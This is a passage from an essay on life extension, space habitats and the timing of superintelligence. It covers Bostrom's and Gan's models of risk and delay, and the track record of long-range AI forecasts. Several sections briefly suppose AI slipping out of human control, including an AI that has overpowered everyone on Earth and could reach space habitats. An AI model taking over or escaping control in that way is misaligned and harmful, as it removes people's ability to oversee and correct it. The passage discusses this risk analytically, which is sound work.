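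In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population over 100 years, assuming that nobody aged after 60 and that women kept having children at the 2005 rate. The projected population grew by only 22 per cent, from 9.1 to 11 million.

The world's population would grow much more than Sweden's. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if births stayed at that level and nobody died, the population would rise from 8.3 billion to about 21 billion in a century. That is twice the peak the United Nations expects. Ringel and colleagues point out that birth rates fell even faster than death rates where malaria declined, but parents there were responding to their children's survival. Saving 90-year-olds might not lower birth rates, and people who stayed young could have children for longer. Overpopulation is therefore a real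 possibility, though it would take generations, so societies would have time to respond.

Entrenched power is a more serious problem. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific ideas win when their opponents die, and there is some evidence for this. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied more than 400 eminent life scientists who died early. After these deaths, scientists who had never worked with them published about 8 per cent more in the dead scientists' fields.

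Ringel and colleagues propose term limits for politicians and changes to academic tenure. They also argue that society changes faster now than it did when lives were shorter. But much of the past gain in life expectancy came from saving children, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if leaders stopped ageing. Term limits are also least likely to bind the rulers who most need them, such as dictators, many of whom leave office only when they die. In September 2025 an open microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and living to 150.

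Ringel and colleagues say the remedy for unequal access is wider access, since banning a treatment would not make the poor any healthier. They expect early treatment to be cheap, and give good sleep and friendship as examples. These are weak examples, because neither would bring anyone close to escape velocity. Rapamycin is already fairly cheap, but some gene therapies for rare diseases cost more than $2 million.

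Delayed access would matter more than it does for most medicines. If poorer people had to wait 20 years for patents to expire, about 45 per cent of today's 60-year-olds would die in the meantime, while richer people of the same age might live for centuries.

### Space as insurance

Supporters of space settlement often describe it as insurance against extinction. Extinction would mean the loss of everyone alive at the time and everyone who might have lived later. The New York Review of Books credits the writer Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan with raising this point about nuclear weapons.

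A habitat's value as insurance depends on which catastrophes it would survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave rough personal estimates of the chance that various dangers will kill everyone, or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, within a century. The last column is for a habitat far from Earth that could make everything it needs.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Would the habitat survive? |
|---|---|---|
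| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Probably, unless someone attacked it |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Probably, if it closed its doors in time |
| AI that humans cannot control | 1 in 10 | Probably not |

A habitat would therefore give the best protection against the least likely dangers. Even after a huge asteroid impact, Earth would have air, water and gravity, so underground shelters would protect people far more cheaply. A habitat is most useful against a pandemic, but only if it no longer needs people or supplies from Earth. The small low-orbit cylinder imports its food and spare parts, so it would not meet that condition.

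Distance offers little protection against AI. Software can reach the Moon in just over a second, and robots run by AI would probably build and maintain an orbital habitat. An AI system that had overpowered everyone on Earth could also build rockets.

### The number of future lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument based on the number of people who could live in the future in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He supposed that ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. With about ten trillion stars, 10^23 people could be alive at once. He estimated that every second of delay in settling these stars loses about 100 trillion potential lives.

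Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although the preceding argument seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than one per cent of the available time. For someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

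The argument holds only if failing to create a happy person is a loss in the same way as a death. Many people reject this because nobody exists to miss out. Even those who accept it have no reason to rush into space if settlement adds to the risk.

### Deudney's case against settlement

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make humanity less safe. He points out that ballistic missiles travel through space and have already made nuclear war faster and more dangerous. A large space industry would add new weapons, because equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it, as Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994. A 100-metre asteroid arriving at 20 kilometres a second would release as much energy as about 60 million tonnes of TNT, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

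Deudney also expects settlers and people on Earth to grow apart because they would live under different conditions and have different interests. Settlers might eventually alter their own biology so much that neither group saw the other as the same species. He argues that tyranny would also be easier, because whoever controls a habitat's air can threaten to cut it off and residents cannot easily leave. A state that dominated the orbits around Earth could threaten everyone on Earth. He would keep using space for environmental monitoring and arms control but would give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future.

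O'Neill, by contrast, thought abundant land and energy would remove reasons for war, and that many small habitats would let people choose how to live. The asteroid weapons Deudney warns about also have limits. Redirecting an asteroid usually takes years, and astronomers might see it coming in time to deflect it. If cautious countries gave up space settlement, less cautious ones might take their place.

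The dispute is mainly about a large and independent space civilisation. A few towns in low orbit would add little danger, since they would depend on Earth and rockets already exist, but they would add just as little to humanity's chances of survival. Distance, independence and heavy industry make settlements useful as insurance, but they are also the features that worry Deudney.

### Control and the speed of a takeoff

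Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A takeoff would be beneficial only if that condition held. But according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote late in life that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

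Ord worries that a tenfold speed-up would leave society a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. The European Union took 40 months to turn its proposed AI Act into law. At ten times the usual pace, AI would make 33 years of progress in that time. A company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the usual pace, which could give it a dangerous amount of power.

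AI could also help people respond, for example by testing new systems or drafting rules. But people would first need to know they could trust this help, and elections and treaty negotiations would still take time.

### Whether to hurry for people alive today

One strong reason for speed is that about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future generations aside and asks when launching AI far more capable than humans would give people already alive the longest lives. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since people are also dying while they wait.

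In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live about 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, they can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

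He then allows for safety research during a delay. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The average is highest when

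t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
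| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Suppose launching advanced AI today has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by a tenth each year. An immediate launch would give people alive today 700 more years on average. Waiting 9.4 years would raise the average to about 910, although a fifth of these people would die during the wait and the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing the rest. Waiting 37 years would cut the risk to 1 per cent, but the average would fall to about 570 years because most people alive today would already be dead.

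Bostrom also tests other assumptions. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait in this example rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

His more detailed model assumes safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study it directly. On that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful countries or the military, or turn into a permanent ban.

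### Who would bear the risk

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. In the example above, it would be worth waiting beyond year nine, because another year of safety work would still lower the risk by almost two percentage points, while about 1 per cent of people would die.

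An 80-year-old with a 6.7 per cent yearly risk of death would still have reason to hurry, since the same formula gives a wait of only two and a half years. Bostrom says sick and poor people also have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would wait longer, but Bostrom rejects that view. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

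The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model leaves out future generations and much of what living people care about. He guesses that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. This last objection is the strongest, because nobody could opt out of the launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

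In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. In the simplest model, a 3 per cent chance of success would have justified the gamble. Bostrom replied that he considers the model's moral view only one part of a reasonable position. Another commenter cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that Häggström may overestimate how much people care about the distant future.

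Bostrom also notes that the risk in his model can represent the share of people a launch is expected to kill. Under the simplest version, it would therefore be acceptable to kill 96 per cent of humanity with certainty so that the rest could live 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which supports his caveat that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Where the three outcomes meet

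Bostrom's 2003 argument gives a very different answer to the example with a starting risk of 50 per cent. Waiting 37 years instead of 9.4 lowers the risk of extinction by about 18 percentage points. If each point is worth a delay of ten million years, anyone who counts future lives equally would accept another 28 years. Habitats can't reconcile the two answers, because they would probably not survive a hostile AI.

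The answers for people alive today and for future generations are closer when the delay is short. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a leading AI company whose rivals would need about a year to catch up if it stopped. The risk of losing control of AI is 75 per cent at full speed, but falls to 8 per cent if the company uses the extra time and spare computing power for safety research. Even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate, 2.5 per cent of people would die during a year's delay, so the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today as well as for future generations.

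That result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the company must cut the danger from its final model 57-fold to stay within a monthly limit on risk. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 available months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

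Progress against ageing could also give people alive today a reason to delay superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an 80 per cent starting risk, the best pause lasts 6.3 years at today's death rates but 18 years if medicine has already reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Less powerful AI might help to develop such treatments.

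## How far forecasts of this kind can be trusted

Most forecasters have predicted dates that were too early for superhuman machines, space colonies and very long lives. But in recent years experts have repeatedly predicted dates that were too late for particular AI results, and in November 2026 one result arrived about nine years before the date in the leading forecast. So moving every date in the same direction would not correct the errors.

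### Dates that have passed

| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 1965 | By 2000 | Did not happen |
| O'Neill: a colony of 10,000 people | 1974 | 1988 at the earliest | Did not happen |
| O'Neill: a cylinder 32 kilometres long | 1974 | 2008 at the earliest | Did not happen |
| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
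| Kurzweil: life expectancy rising by over a year per year | 2001 | By 2011 | Did not happen |
| De Grey: tripling the time middle-aged mice have left | 2004 | 2014, with enough funding | Did not happen |
| De Grey: even odds of escape velocity | 2021 | 2036 | Open |

Vinge's forecast has held up best. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. With four years left until 2030, AI has overtaken people in mathematics but, in METR's tests, not in research judgement.

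De Grey admitted that his timeframe for mice "could be way off" even with the $100 million a year he asked for. The SENS Research Foundation, the charity he helped to found, typically spent a few million dollars a year, so nobody tested the forecast at that level of funding. His date of 2036 doesn't depend on a set level of funding, but it looks hard to meet. Results from the next large mouse study are due in 2028, which would leave only eight years, about enough to develop one new drug even with AI's help.

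Kurzweil has pushed back his date for escape velocity. In 2001 he expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, but actual gains have stayed far below that. His later dates fell between 2028 and 2030, and by July 2026 he was talking about 2032, as Gefen (2026) reports in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. His date was about six years away in both 2024 and 2026.

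### How well Kurzweil has done

Kurzweil has published enough dated predictions for other people to score them. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, most of them from a book he published in 1999. He rated 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct.

Independent scorers gave the book's forecasts lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the plan to take Mercury apart, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. The ratings were about evenly divided between right and wrong. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers rate 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, and they judged more than half plainly false.

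Getting half of ten-year technology forecasts right is respectable, but these ratings don't account for how hard each forecast was. A forecast that computers would get faster counts as much as a surprising one, and nobody scored a simpler method on the same questions for comparison. Some forecasts were early rather than wrong. Kurzweil expected people in 2019 to be starting relationships with automated companions and teachers, which describes 2026 much better.

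A forecast that is too early matters more for escape velocity than for most technologies. At the death rates used above, only about a third of today's 80-year-olds would survive a ten-year delay.

Kurzweil's economic forecast did worse. In 2001 he wrote that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) that between 2002 and 2024 growth passed that rate only in 2004, during a housing boom, and in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but seven years later the US was in its deepest recession since the Great Depression. Kurzweil argues that official statistics miss the value of free digital products. He may be right, but his forecast was about measured growth, and he left the passage out of later reprints.

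His AI forecasts look much stronger. Since 1999 he has expected computers to match human intelligence by 2029, which most experts then considered far too early. By January 2026, according to FAI, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "strong" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, in 2033. Kurzweil extends exponential trends in computing, a method that has worked best where progress depended mostly on more computing. Longer lives also depend on clinical trials, and economic growth also depends on businesses changing how they work.

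### Results that came sooner than expected

| AI result | Earlier forecast | Happened in |
|---|---|---|
| Beating a top professional at the board game Go | In 2014, the author of a leading Go program guessed ten more years | 2016 |
| Scoring 50 per cent on MATH, a test of competition problems | In 2021, forecasters expected 13 per cent by mid-2022 | Mid-2022 |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | In 2022, AI experts gave it a 9 per cent chance by 2025 | 2025 |
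| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | In November 2026, Metaculus users expected 2035 | November 2026 |

The last and most striking case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for a proof. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a proof by AI was still several years off. He recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

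The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm every step.

The Metaculus figure slightly exaggerates the error. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that many users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though he thinks still much later than 2026. Claude's forecast was no better. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent and said that anything above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated.

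Experts in a more careful survey made a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly questions a large panel of AI experts and about 60 "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) explains that most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence agency. In August and September 2025, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. About a year after the survey, OpenAI solved another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem,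 which concerns the flow of fluids.

The rules make the panel's answers easier to defend. A solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication, so a proof from autumn 2026 can't count before late 2028. The 10 per cent for 2027 was, if anything, too high. The rule does less to justify the 20 per cent by 2030.

The panel's written reasons are more informative than its numbers. Panelists who gave low probabilities often argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent new ones. Those who gave high ones often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve one within a year and a half. DeepMind wasn't first, but his date was only about two months too early. The Clay Institute's president had said in June 2025 that AI was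 "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 40 per cent by 2030, largely because of Hassabis's statement. He was more cautious than the experts about driverless taxis. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he expects them to provide 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the median expert's 7.3 per cent, because companies must build the cars and win over regulators one city at a time. In these respects, orbital habitats and treatments for ageing are much more like driverless taxis than like a proof.

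The surprising proof in mathematics is stronger evidence about AI research. Some people responded to it by saying the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström reports that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepted this but replied that much better AI algorithms might also be easier to find than expected.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the probability betting markets gave to someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz thinks the old figure was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

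### What experts and the public expect now

The institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The panel estimated the probability that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the likely year if so.

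The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave the event an 80 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' forecasts imply roughly a 20 per cent probability by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The date with even odds is therefore closer to 2058 than to 2050.

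Another question, closer to the singularity, used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11 per cent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 per cent. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

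The panel's short-term forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that scores on AI tests had risen faster than most panellists expected in the near term.

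People who build AI expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public by asking when AI would be able to do various tasks as well as a skilled professional. Of the staff, 91 per cent thought it could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

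The surveys covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, all in August 2026. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 박정환 (2026) notes that the adults came from an opt-in online panel and could answer "don't know", while the employees could only skip a question. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. When the researchers surveyed the public again in September, the 39 per cent had risen to 44.

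The researchers also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median US growth rate implied for 2030 was 5.4 per cent from the public's answers and 17.1 per cent from employees' answers. Both are well above 3.5 per cent, a rate the economy exceeded only twice in 23 years.

Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, so they may be better informed. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join an AI company, and many of them will profit if it does. The survey can't separate these explanations. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so they disagree mostly about how fast it will improve.

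Pollsters have paid less attention to the other two scenarios. The Pew Research Center's 2013 report *Living to 120 and Beyond* found that about a quarter of American adults expected the average American to live to at least 120 by 2050. Life expectancy was then about 79, so it would have had to rise by 1.1 years per year, slightly faster than escape velocity. In a 2014 Pew survey, a third of adults expected people to have colonised other planets within 50 years. Both surveys polled the general public, not experts, and the second was about planets rather than orbital habitats.

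### Why long-range forecasts are hard to judge

Luke Muehlhauser examined the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He found it difficult to learn much because most forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong, few included probabilities, and the data needed to check them were often missing. There was also usually no simple alternative method to compare them with.

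In one of the few long studies, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues checked forecasts about world politics up to 25 years after experts had made them. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. But these questions concerned things that change slowly, unlike any of the three scenarios.

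Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored more fairly, but it takes many of them to judge a forecaster's skill. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the Clay Institute accepts one of the AI solutions by 2030, the panel's 20 per cent will score 0.8², or 0.64, and Mayland's 40 per cent will score 0.36. Someone who had said 50 per cent would beat both with 0.25, so the result of a single question is weak evidence of skill.

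Even ten questions give little evidence of whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 70 per cent chance each, and only five happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer happen about 15 per cent of the time. If the forecasts were for 20 years ahead, collecting another ten results would take another 20 years.

Forecasters also project trends past the point where their causes end. The race with the Soviet Union drove NASA's annual budget from $1.8 billion in 1962 to $5 billion by 1965. Law writes that American engineers had been working towards a Moon landing in the mid-to-late 1970s before President Kennedy made it a national goal, so success in 1969 came years ahead of schedule. NASA then commissioned designs for a 12-person laboratory to launch in 1977, as a step towards a station for 100 people. But with the race won,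 annual spending had fallen to just over $3 billion by 1974, and NASA built neither the laboratory nor the station.

Forecasts based on the growth in computation used to train the largest AI models have a similar weakness. Anyone who extends that growth to 2040 assumes that companies will keep finding more money, chips and electricity, or that AI will make up for any shortfall.

### When several things have to go right

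Each of the three scenarios requires several things to happen. If a forecast depends on five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Someone who thinks each step is likely can easily overestimate the chance that they all succeed.

The same calculation can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or roughly 2 per cent overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages has probably shown strengths that will help in later ones, so Silver should have given Trump much higher than a 50 per cent chance at those later stages.

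Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes extremely capable. Each of five steps has a 95 per cent chance of success if it does and a 45 per cent chance if it doesn't, so each step's overall chance is 70 per cent. All five succeed about 40 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as they would if the steps were unrelated.

An outcome is also more likely if there is more than one way to reach it. If two independent routes each have a 17 per cent chance of working, there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one works. De Grey's repairs and Sinclair's reprogramming might be two routes to longer lives, although they would not be fully independent because they would share some obstacles, such as slow trials.

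Capable AI would help build orbital habitats by improving rockets, robot builders and farming. It would do much less to make a spinning habitat safe for children, and nothing obvious to make people want to leave Earth. The probabilities of those last two steps still multiply in the ordinary way.

Adding up the median time for each step is another mistake, because it can make the total too short. Suppose five steps must follow one another, and each has an even chance of being finished within five years of starting. If the chance of finishing a step stays the same from year to year, the whole sequence has an even chance of being finished within about 34 years, rather than the 25 that adding the medians gives. The total is longer because a step can finish at most five years early but can run late by decades.

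### Forecast or creed

Some critics think that the three scenarios resemble a religion more than a forecast. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and writer Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence, space settlement and the defeat of death belong to one ideology of technological salvation. In his view, this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one and promises endless growth and an escape from all limits. Becker thinks it appeals to billionaires because it lets them present their businesses as saving humanity and give less attention to today's problems.

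He also disputes the forecasts themselves, including the idea that moving into space would let growth continue. If humanity's energy use kept rising by 3 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven overlapping movements can be traced back to twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for these movements, which range from transhumanism, which wants to improve human beings through technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. In their view, a system meant to do everything cannot be properly tested for safety because it has no defined purpose. They would rather engineers built AI for specific tasks.

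People can believe something for bad reasons and still be right. Death rates, launch prices and the pace of AI research don't depend on what anyone hopes. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion also dread it, including Häggström, who fears that it could soon cause humanity to lose control of the world. Critics can explain this dread as religious too, since religions have apocalypses as well as heavens, but an explanation that fits both hope and dread can't show that either is mistaken.

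Parts of the charge can be tested. If forecasts of AI were mainly wishes for rescue, people would tend to predict that it would arrive just in time to save them. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked 95 predictions of human-level AI for this pattern and found no sign of it. They also found that more than a third of the predictions fell 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and of earlier forecasters who had already been wrong. The panel's median of 2050 is 24 years away, which is in the same range.

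A creed should also resist evidence, whereas AI forecasters have recently revised their dates in response to it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the published dates of a number of forecasters. They mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. Believers defending a doctrine would have had little reason to push AGI further away in 2025. These revisions don't prove that the forecasts are accurate, however, and forecasters can also go wrong by following the latest news too closely.

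The motives of whoever makes a claim matter most when outsiders can't check the evidence. Kurzweil gave his own predictions a score of 86 per cent and volunteers gave them a much lower one, which shows how much a score can depend on who does the marking. The same caution applies to Anthropic's redacted data on AI research, even though METR saw them, and to a company's claims about its own longevity drug.

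Belief can also help make a forecast come true. Bezos and Musk grew up with ideas like O'Neill's about living in space, and either could pay thousands of times the $5 million that Congress refused O'Neill.
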